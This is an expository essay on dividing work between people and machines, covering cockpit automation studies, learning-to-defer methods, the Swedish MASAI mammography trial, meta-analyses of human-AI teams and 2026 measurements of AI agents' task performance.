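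De Winter and Dodou found the alternatives either too vague or too narrow. An engineer cannot use theories of teamwork between people and machines to decide whether to automate a particular function. Some of the detailed mathematical methods cover only one situation. One method set the delay between messages on a car's display by estimating the driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road. De Winter and Dodou questioned whether it would work outside the laboratory.

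De Winter and Dodou's defense of the list is more convincing as a description of how work is divided than as a guide to design. They cite a 1997 review in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. But designers who follow the list will build systems that match it whether or not those systems work well, so its wide use does not show that it leads to good designs. De Winter and Dodou are more convincing when they argue that designers still have to decide who does each task, however well the machine works in a team.

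### Simulated Moon landings

Trying every possible allocation with real operators usually costs too much. Wen's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer simulation to compare eight ways of dividing the work of a Moon landing between one pilot and an automatic system.

The simulated lander starts 500 feet above a patch of ground 180 meters square. The automatic system scans the ground for hazards and suggests three landing points in order of preference. Wen divided the job into four tasks: deciding whether to use the suggestions, choosing among them, picking a point independently if the suggestions are rejected, and flying to the chosen point. Only the pilot could pick a point independently. Either the pilot or the automatic system could do each of the other three tasks, which gives eight possible allocations. Wen simulated each one 20 times, for a total of 160 runs.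 The pilot in these runs was a mathematical model whose errors, delays and priorities varied randomly between runs.

In the best allocation, the automation decided to use its own suggestions, the simulated pilot chose among them, and the automation flew. This allocation landed significantly closer to the chosen point than the allocations with similar fuel use. Manual flying made fuel use less predictable. Letting the simulated pilot choose the landing point made accuracy vary about as much as letting the pilot fly, perhaps because some of the chosen points were harder to reach. Full automation produced exactly the same landing in every run but was not the best allocation.

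The result fits the rule of giving people the decisions and machines the time-consuming work, but it depends heavily on how Wen built the model. The simulated pilot considered fuel when choosing a point, while the automation always took its own first suggestion. An engineer could remove part of the pilot's advantage by programming the automation to weigh fuel too. Wen also scored the results by fuel and by distance from the chosen point, so a landing at a poorly chosen point could still score well, although choosing well is the main reason to involve a person. Every run used the same map, and none included anything unexpected. Wen acknowledges that this kind of simulation leaves out people's flexibility in unexpected situations.

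Wen then tested whether people choose a landing point differently depending on who is likely to fly. Eleven people each completed 68 trials in a cockpit simulator. A person chose the landing point in every trial, so the experiment did not test the ranking of the eight allocations. The goal was to land as close as possible to a point of interest on the edge of a hazardous area, and participants lost 10 points for touching the hazard. Before each choice, they learned whether they would definitely fly the landing or had only a 25% chance of having to. In 20 trials they chose for themselves and flew 14 of the landings by hand. In the other 48 they chose for an imaginary pilot whose past landing errors appeared on a plot, and nobody flew.

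Participants adjusted their choices to allow for the pilot's usual error, and adjusted them less when the automation would probably fly. When they relied on memories of their own landings, they corrected only for errors along the direction of flight, the direction that mattered for avoiding the hazard. With the plots, they also corrected for sideways errors. Two of the 11 participants reported aiming closer to the hazard, or inside it, when they were certain to fly, because they expected their usual error to carry them clear.

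On a small scale, this supports Dekker and Woods, because changing who would fly also changed how people did a different task. It also suggests that operators who have to plan around their own errors would benefit from seeing a record of those errors.

Of 154 manual landings, 30 ended in the hazardous area and 37 exceeded the horizontal speed limit. But none of the participants had ever flown an aircraft, and Wen did not simulate the touchdown when the automation flew, so the trials show little about how trained pilots would compare with a machine.

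### What AI can do in late 2026

AI models have changed the comparison more than any other recent machine, and some of the most detailed measurements concern software and AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original measurements showed time horizons doubling every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

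Estimates of time horizons are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests contained few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated how long people would need for them. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Progress is clearly fast, but a designer cannot use a time horizon to decide whether a person or a machine should do a particular task.

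A machine that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at how long a task can be for models to complete it 80% of the time. This had reached 4 hours on METR's tasks by early 2026, but for real work inside AI companies, Naam estimates about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

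Naam attributes the gap mainly to real work being messy, whereas a benchmark has to use tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. METR's task lengths also come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. The two kinds of figure therefore don't measure quite the same thing, but a designer should still rely on workplace results before benchmark results.

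OpenAI's figures also show how much success depends on the kind of work. From March to October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives further figures for broad categories of work, which appear in this table with the results for particular tasks:

| Work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
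|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

A training run is the long computation in which an AI model learns. Agents succeed more than twice as often at monitoring a training run as at launching one, though an outsider might see both as parts of the same job. Their success at monitoring fits the 1951 proposal to give that work to machines. But without measurements of researchers on the same tasks, the table cannot show whether people or agents do them better. It also doesn't show the consequences of failures. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

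The figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI warned in it that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so the rise in success may not come from better models alone. By their own assessment, OpenAI's researchers were still better than the models at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one of them doubted that the advantage in choosing ideas would last long.

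METR found a similar weakness in tests of judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and so works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on several measures, though perhaps not as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

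### The eleven statements today

The five statements in favor of machines have held up much better than the six in favor of people:

| Statement from 1951 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| People are better at detecting faint light and sound | No. Some instruments can detect a single photon |
| People are better at recognizing patterns | Not in general. It depends on the task |
| People are better at improvising | Partly. Agents can change their approach during a task, with uneven results |
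| People are better at long-term storage and recall | Not for storage. Finding the relevant part depends on the task |
| People are better at inductive reasoning | Not in general. Machine learning draws general patterns from examples |
| People are better at judgment | Yes, for some work with results that are hard to check |
| Machines are better at quick responses and smooth force | Yes |
| Machines are better at repetitive routine work | Yes, though AI agents are less consistent than ordinary programs |
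| Machines are better at brief storage and complete erasure | Yes |
| Machines are better at deductive reasoning and computation | Yes, especially computation |
| Machines are better at doing many things at once | Yes |

People lost some of their advantage in pattern recognition early. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou cited studies in which computers recognized faces and read lips better than people under certain conditions. Judgment is the strongest remaining human advantage, but the 2026 evidence for it comes from a few kinds of AI research. The judgment of judges or doctors would need to be measured separately.

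The table describes the best available machines, and the one a designer can buy may be much worse. An office with a ten-year-old scanning system may still need people to read bad handwriting, even if newer systems can read it.

Comparisons also go out of date quickly. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes AI models. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Designers should therefore record which version of a machine they measured and repeat the comparison when the version changes.

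## Sending each case to a person or a machine

The insurance office did best when the machine checked ordinary claims and a person checked unusual ones, but someone had to tell them apart first. In many systems the machine does this sorting itself. It decides some cases and defers others, meaning it passes them to a person to decide.

The machine decides whether to defer a case to a person in four steps. It first gives the case a score, such as 0.93 for "genuine claim". It then converts the score into its chance of being wrong, which is 7% here if its scores are accurate. Next, it multiplies that chance by the cost of a mistake. Finally, it compares the result with the expected cost of using a person, which includes wages, the person's own mistakes and any harm from waiting, and defers if the person would cost less. If the time margin is negative, meaning a person can't decide in time, deferring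 is useless however unsure the machine is.

Suppose an office has 1,000 cases, of which the machine finds 800 easy and 200 hard:

| | Errors on 800 easy cases | Errors on 200 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 16 (2%) | 40 (20%) | 56 (5.6%) |
| People alone | 40 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 60 (6.0%) |
| Machine on easy cases, people on hard ones | 16 (2%) | 20 (10%) | 36 (3.6%) |

Splitting the cases removes more than a third of the machine's errors, although neither the machine nor the people have improved. People also handle 200 cases instead of 1,000.

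### The mathematics of deferral

The oldest formula for deferral is Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow worked out for machines that read printed characters, in papers of 1957 and 1970. Let e(x) be the machine's chance of error on case x, and let d be the cost of handing a case over, as a fraction of the cost of an error. The machine should hand the case over when

e(x) > d

In the insurance office, an error on an ordinary claim costs $50. A person's check costs $2 in wages, and the person gets 2% of these claims wrong, which adds $1 on average. Handing a claim to a person therefore costs $3, so the threshold d is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. The machine keeps a claim if it has a 5% chance of getting it wrong and passes it on if the chance is 7%.

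Chow's rule uses the same d for every case, as if people were equally good at all of them. But a blurred document may be hard for everyone. If the machine has a 10% chance of misreading it and a person has a 30% chance, Chow's rule still sends it to the person. "Learning to defer" corrects this by also estimating the person's chance of error on the particular case, h(x). If c is the cost of the person's time as a fraction of the cost of an error, the machine should defer when

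e(x) > h(x) + c

For the ordinary claim, h(x) is 2% and c is 4%, so the threshold is again 6%. For the blurred document, the threshold rises to 34%, and that document stays with the machine.

Madras and colleagues introduced this approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). They trained a model together with its deferral rule, so that the model could adapt to the strengths and weaknesses of the decision-maker who would receive the deferred cases. At every rate of deferral they compared, this system was more accurate than one that deferred based only on its own uncertainty. The best versions also outperformed both the decision-maker alone and an ordinary model alone.

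Such a system is hard to train because its number of errors changes in jumps. Models usually learn through many small adjustments, each of which slightly reduces a measure of error. But a small adjustment to a deferral rule usually changes no decisions, and occasionally it switches a case between the person and the machine. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. They want the substitute to be consistent, meaning that a model that minimizes it also minimizes the true loss.

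Mozannar and Sontag gave the first consistent surrogate loss for learning when to defer to a person in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They treated "ask the person" as one more possible answer. A model that chooses among three diagnoses gets a fourth option, which is rewarded in training whenever the person's recorded answer was right. The method needs records of what people decided on the same kind of case, and those records usually date from before the machine began choosing which cases people see.

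In 2023, Mozannar and others showed that the existing substitutes could miss a perfect combination of model and deferral rule even when the chosen type of model included one. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses how to find a substitute that avoids this flaw and is still consistent. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) deals with several experts, each with a separate cost. An expert can be a person or another model, so a hospital could send a scan to a junior doctor, a specialist or a larger program.

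*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) drops the extra answer. Its method estimates the probability of each possible answer and, separately, each expert's chance of being right, then compares them. The paper proves a limit on how much a system can lose through bad routing, which depends on how inaccurate those estimates are. An assessor may find this version easier to inspect because anyone can compare each expert's estimated chance of being right with how often that expert is right.

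AI models that work through long tasks also need to choose when to involve a person. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), from October, measures how well each model works alone, then varies where its human teammate has an advantage. This helps distinguish models that involve people where people are better from models that involve them because the models are weak, which counting requests for help would not do.

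### What breaks the split

The 3.6% error rate depends on the machine correctly identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong. A machine is well calibrated if its estimated chances of error match how often it is wrong. For example, it should get about 10% of the cases it rates at a 10% chance of error wrong. Suppose the machine is overconfident about 100 of the 200 hard cases and keeps them. It gets 20 of them wrong, people get 10 of the other 100 wrong, and the 16 errors on easy cases bring the total to 46. If the machine's confidence is unrelated to difficulty, it sends people a random 200 cases, and the total is about 57 errors, slightly worse than the machine alone.

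Calibration can also fail when a machine is moved to a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial installation of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, where it did not affect patients' care. The images differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold for flagging a case needed resetting. This kind of fault is fairly easy to repair if the machine still ranks cases in the right order, but much harder if it assigns high confidence to the wrong cases.

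The split also depends on people doing as well on hard cases as they did before. If their error rate on the 200 hard cases doubles from 10% to 20%, they make 40 errors instead of 20, and the total returns to 56. The office is then paying people without reducing errors.

Most evaluations of deferral assume this does not happen. Researchers collect people's answers and a machine's answers separately, then calculate what a split would have achieved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine anonymized real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. They handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one group saw all the AI's predictions.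 The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were probably wrong.

On those difficult diagnoses, clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Wrong predictions from the AI reduced this to 50%. When the AI deferred, clinicians were right 55% of the time, and the difference from 62% could be due to chance. But the share of cases in which they failed to treat a condition that was present rose from 31% without AI to 42% when the AI deferred, a statistically significant increase. Unnecessary treatment hardly changed.

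Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to establish that difference. The clinicians were also answering an online survey rather than treating real patients.

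An earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), had a more encouraging result. People working on a wildlife conservation task did significantly better when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. In that experiment the AI either gave its whole answer or withheld it, whereas the clinicians saw some of their AI's predictions for a patient and not others. Designers cannot assume that either result will apply to a new system.

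### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomized test of routing by a machine's score comes from breast cancer screening. In standard Swedish practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the main results of the MASAI trial, which compared this practice with AI-supported reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other.

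The AI, a program called Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The program also supported radiologists in detecting cancers. It never decided a case alone, so this arrangement was milder than full deferral.

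Most of the work saved comes from dropping second readings. If a tenth of examinations score 10 and are read twice, 100 women need 90 + (2 × 10) = 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The actual cut in reading workload was 44%, according to the trial's interim report on the first 80,033 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, repeats that figure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 with standard reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. False positives were 1.5% in both groups.

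By the end of the trial the results were these:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

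The first row comes from the expert panel and the rest from Gommers and colleagues. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers were the trial's main outcome because they include the ones that screening missed. The trial tested whether AI support raised their rate by more than 20%, and narrowly ruled that out. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

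The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to women. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Many would probably have turned up at that screening or later, and those women gained earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thought the benefit was real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. A real benefit is also more plausible because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

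*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* makes clear that the trial used AI both to choose the number of readers and to help those readers find cancers. The results don't show how much each use contributed. Separating these effects would require a third group in which the AI's score set the number of readers but the radiologists got no other help. The trial also had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

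The trial's results also come from one screening program and one version of the software. In a Norwegian comparison of two versions of Transpara, the older version, used in the trial, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. An update would therefore change which women the same rule sends to a second reader. The share of interval cancers with the top score was about 45% for both versions. In a separate study, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, it was 40%. Under the trial's rule, only one reader would have examined the screening images for more than half of these cancers, although some of the cancers may not have been visible at the time.

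### When people and machines decide the same case

A simpler design shows the machine's answer to a person, who then decides every case. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations, so that experiments with different scoring could be compared.

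People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Both findings would hold if, for example, people alone scored 60, the AI alone scored 80, and people with AI scored 75. The AI would then have raised people's scores by 15 points, but their involvement would have lowered the AI's score by 5.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, accuracy at detecting fake hotel reviews was 55% for people, 73% for the AI, and 69% for people with the AI's advice. On the same experiment's bird identification task, the figures were 81%, 73%, and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also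 know when to distrust the advice. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its reasons, made no significant difference on average.

Combining people and AI reduced performance on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of answers. It appeared to improve performance on creative tasks, such as writing, though that could be due to chance. Results varied widely between experiments, and the AI systems date from mid-2023 or earlier. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to people and AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. Three experiments are far too few to prove that splitting the work this way helps.

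The mammography trial is consistent with this. It compared radiologists with AI to radiologists without it, and the pooled experiments also found a clear benefit in that kind of comparison.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) examines why people use good advice badly. The paper first appeared in July 2023 and was revised as recently as August 2026, but the AI it tested is a chest X-ray program from 2019. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists judged X-rays with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. The correct answer was the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists, so the scores measure agreement with experts rather than with confirmed diagnoses.

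The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history did improve accuracy, which shows that the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

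Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI, which has detected only the same shadow, puts it at 40%. The AI has added no new information, so the estimate should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treated the AI's figure as separate evidence would multiply odds of 3 to 7 by 6, because the odds at 40% are six times the odds at 10%. That gives odds of 18 to 7, or 72%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for their radiologists, the answer would be about 43%, which is still too high.

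AI helped 48% of the radiologists in the sample, and later work has tried to identify which ones. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and others reanalyzed the data in 2024 and found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. In 2026 Martin found larger gains among people who judged their own accuracy more realistically.

### Why splitting can succeed where advice fails

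A person who receives a machine's advice has to judge in every case whether to trust it. People who are less accurate than the machine tend to be bad at this. A deferral rule moves that judgment to a designer, who can make it once, from measured error rates. If the person sees only the case and not the machine's prediction, they also can't double-count evidence that the prediction already reflects. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) similarly shows mathematically that, unless the person's and the machine's estimates are independent, a reliable gain from collaboration depends on knowing something about how the two behave together, such as the kinds of case in which one has a clear advantage.

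When Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best arrangement for their X-rays, they gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Even when they assumed that missing a condition was extremely harmful, radiologists took part in only 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The calculation used past answers and has the weakness that Jabbour and colleagues exposed.

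Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, went further and ran the split on people. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. From a first round with 1,501 participants, the researchers calculated which statements the AI should decide, then tested the arrangement on new participants:

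| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Split, with people not seeing the AI's estimate | 74.7% |
| Split, with people seeing it | 74.9% |

In the best arrangement, the AI decided whenever it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. In the first round, when the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate did worse than if they had copied it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. Showing people the estimate on the statements left to them added almost nothing.

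The split beat the AI alone by only 1.6 percentage points, and that gain shrinks as models improve. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, but they estimated how the best split would perform with it. That split would still send people a substantial, though much smaller, share of statements, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. For a task like this, the reason to keep people involved now has to be something other than average accuracy, such as responsibility or the harm from rare errors.

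Splitting cases between people and AI also wastes information. In the X-ray study, an ideal statistical combination of the radiologist's and the AI's estimates was more accurate than either. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves, for its model, that a person who combined the evidence correctly would always add something. A person who ignores the overlap between their own information and the AI's will eventually do worse than the AI alone as it improves. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested teaching people to combine evidence better, or training AI on the information that people are not already using, which would make its advice less accurate by itself but more useful to them.

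Splitting also prevents people from overriding the machine in the cases they never see, which contain 16 of the 36 remaining errors in the example of 1,000 cases. The mammography trial avoided this by having a radiologist read every examination, though this reduced the saving in work. A safeguard that takes less work is to send people a random sample of the cases the machine would have kept, which also lets them go on seeing ordinary cases. But a sample of 40 from the 800 easy cases would contain only about one error, so the office would need many such samples to notice that the machine's error rate had doubled from 2% to 4%.

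## Shifting work when people are overloaded

The deferral rules described so far depend only on the case, not on how busy the person is. In the insurance office, an ordinary claim with a 7% chance of machine error goes to a person even if 50 other claims are already waiting. Dynamic allocation can correct this by moving tasks to the machine when people have too much to do and back to people when they have time.

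Researchers call automation adaptive when the shift depends on criteria such as workload or performance. Inagaki notes that the change to Runway 19 was dynamic but not adaptive, because neither workload nor performance prompted it.

### One queue with two servers

Rouse's group developed an early adaptive scheme for the cockpit. In the group's 1976 report, Rex Walden described a simulated cockpit for measuring how people cope without help, Joel Greenstein worked on a model of how a person chooses among several tasks, and Yee-Yeen Chu considered when a computer should step in. The group treated the cockpit as a queue at a bank. The customers are events that need attention, such as a fault in the fuel system, and the pilot and the computer are two clerks serving the same line. Flying takes priority, so when the aircraft drifts off course, the pilot leaves any other task unfinished and corrects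 the drift.

The designer has to choose when the computer starts taking on tasks. If running it and switching it on and off had almost no drawbacks, the best policy would be to leave it on all the time. Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, gave two reasons for a more limited role. They thought people would probably be better than the computer at these tasks but short of time, and they knew that people with too little to do become less attentive. In an earlier experiment by Walden and Rouse, participants raised more false alarms when the flying was easy and events were rare.

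Their rule adds up the waiting events, weighted by importance:

N = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + cₖnₖ

Here n₁ is the number of events waiting in the first subsystem, such as the engines, and c₁ measures how serious it is to keep one of them waiting. The computer switches on when a new event pushes N above a threshold M, and off when N falls below a lower threshold m. Suppose M is 3, an engine event counts as 3 and a cabin temperature event counts as 1. One of each gives N = 4, so the computer switches on. Three cabin events give N = 3, so it stays off.

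The gap between the two thresholds keeps the computer from switching on and off with every event. Chu took the idea from queueing theory, where Blackburn and others had shown that a rule of this form is optimal for certain simple queues when switching the server on or off carries a penalty.

To find suitable values of M, Chu and Rouse simulated 10,000 events in six equally important subsystems, with a pilot who was busy 70% of the time. The computer worked as fast as the pilot and switched off when nothing was waiting. The high rate of events was twice the low one:

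| | M at the low rate | M at the high rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot has no flying to do | 7 | 3 |
| Pilot is also flying | 3 | 1 |

If every event counts as 1, the computer starts helping a lightly loaded pilot when eight events are waiting, and a heavily loaded pilot when two are.

### Eight students and a simulated Boeing 707

Chu and Rouse tested the scheme on eight trained engineering students over sixteen runs. A screen showed flight instruments, a map of the planned route and six dials for subsystems such as engines and fuel. In some runs the students used a joystick to fly an aircraft that responded like a Boeing 707. In others an autopilot flew, either perfectly or with occasional faults that forced the student to take over. When a dial pointed straight down to signal an event, the student responded by typing the dial's number and working through a checklist.

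When the computer was about to deal with an event, a symbol flashed for four seconds. During that time the student could claim the task, and the computer would turn to something else. Otherwise the computer went ahead, but the student could still override any of its decisions. The program also monitored the keyboard and joystick so that it would not start a task the student was already doing.

The average times from the start of an event to the end of the work on it were:

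| Who flew, and rate of events | No aid | Aid with fixed threshold | Aid with adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, low rate | 9.7 s | 9.8 s | Not tested |
| Autopilot, high rate | 15.8 s | 13.2 s | Not tested |
| Student, low rate | 23.6 s | 17.2 s | Not tested |
| Student, high rate | 27.8 s | 19.2 s | Not tested |
| Autopilot with faults, high rate | 19.0 s | 15.5 s | 13.3 s |

The aid made almost no difference when the autopilot flew and events were rare, since the students had little else to do. It helped most when they flew by hand. At the high rate of events, it cut the average wait by 31% and the standard deviation from about 29 seconds to 12, so very long waits became much less common.

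In the runs with autopilot faults, the fixed version kept the threshold M at 3. The adaptive version lowered M to 1 whenever the student had to fly by hand, so the computer stepped in sooner. This significantly reduced waiting, even though the lower threshold applied for only a small part of each run. The students did not report less effort with the adaptive version than with the fixed one. Chu and Rouse thought the students were probably too busy restoring the autopilot to notice the extra help.

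The aid did not make the students fly more accurately, but the autopilot improved both their flying and their work on the dials. Chu and Rouse think this is probably because flying interrupts the other tasks without being interrupted by them. A designer who can afford to automate only one task therefore has a reason to choose the one that keeps interrupting the rest.

The queueing model matched the results reasonably well, although nobody had adjusted it to fit them. It overestimated the aid's benefit for students flying by hand at the high rate, predicting 19.6 seconds with the aid and 32.9 without.

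The experiment left the override largely untested because the computer never raised a false alarm, missed an event or took a wrong action. The students therefore never had to catch a mistake while overloaded. They were also not pilots, and Chu and Rouse planned to repeat the work in an aircraft simulator with professional crews.

### Who should start the shift

Rouse saw a problem with leaving the decision to the person. As Inagaki recounts, he argued in 1988 that people most need an aid when they have the least attention to spare for managing it. Someone with enough time to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task with little or no help.

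*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collects seven papers from a US Navy research program, one of which supports Rouse's argument. Harris, Hancock and Arthur had eight students track a target, watch gauges and balance fuel tanks in a 100-minute session. During two 20-minute periods, the students could hand the tracking to the computer by pressing a button. They did so for an average of 280 seconds in the first period and only 168 in the second, although they were more tired by then and their fuel errors had more than doubled. The drop could be due to chance, because the students varied so much. But the students with the largest fuel errors used the aid more than others in the first period and rarely in the second.

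People may also leave an aid off because using it is not worth the trouble. In *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (1991; journal version 1993), Kirlik analyzed an experiment with a simulated scout helicopter. Five people each flew the scout while typing commands to four other helicopters. The designers expected them to switch on the autopilot before typing and take back control afterward, since the autopilot flew at no more than 75% of the top manual speed and used more fuel. Nobody did this. Two left the autopilot on almost all the time, one almost never used it, and two switched back and forth for reasons unrelated to typing.

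Setting the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, and most typing took only 5 to 15. If someone needs 10 seconds to type a command and leaves the scout alone, it coasts safely to a stop and they lose 10 seconds of flying. If they use the autopilot, they may lose 10.5 seconds: 7 setting it, the equivalent of 2.5 because it flies more slowly, and 1 switching it off. The command also goes out 7 seconds later, which in an emergency could mean losing a helicopter. For a minute of typing, the autopilot is well worth using, because they lose 23 seconds instead of 60. Kirlik concluded that many participants may have been right to ignore the designers' plan.

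Handing over only part of a task can also add work. In another of the Navy studies, participants reported a higher workload when the computer took over some of the responses to the gauges. They still had to notice each signal and then work out whether they or the computer should respond.

The machine can instead start the shift. Inagaki describes systems that do so after a particular event, such as an alarm, but the same event may overload one person and barely trouble another. A system can also monitor the person's heart rate, pupils or performance. Some people object to constant monitoring, and help comes late if the system waits for performance to fall. A system can also use a model to predict overload, as Chu and Rouse's did, but a good model is hard to build.

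Experiments on whether people or machines should trigger the switch have had mixed results. In the Navy program, Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues let participants choose when to automate a tracking task, then imposed the same pattern of switches on other participants, with a warning before each one. In their preliminary analysis, performance suffered slightly in both groups, but less in the group that chose, and it fell as the number of switches rose. The effect of frequent switching is another reason for a gap between the on and off thresholds. Inagaki cites a 1994 experiment in which the computer's timing seemed to work better than people's when the workload could change abruptly.

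It therefore makes sense to let people decide when to shift work if the workload changes slowly and they are alert, and to have the machine start the shift if the workload may jump or they are tired. Chu and Rouse's four-second window is a useful compromise because an overloaded person gets help without doing anything. But the window depends on the machine being reliable, since an overloaded person may also fail to stop a wrong action.

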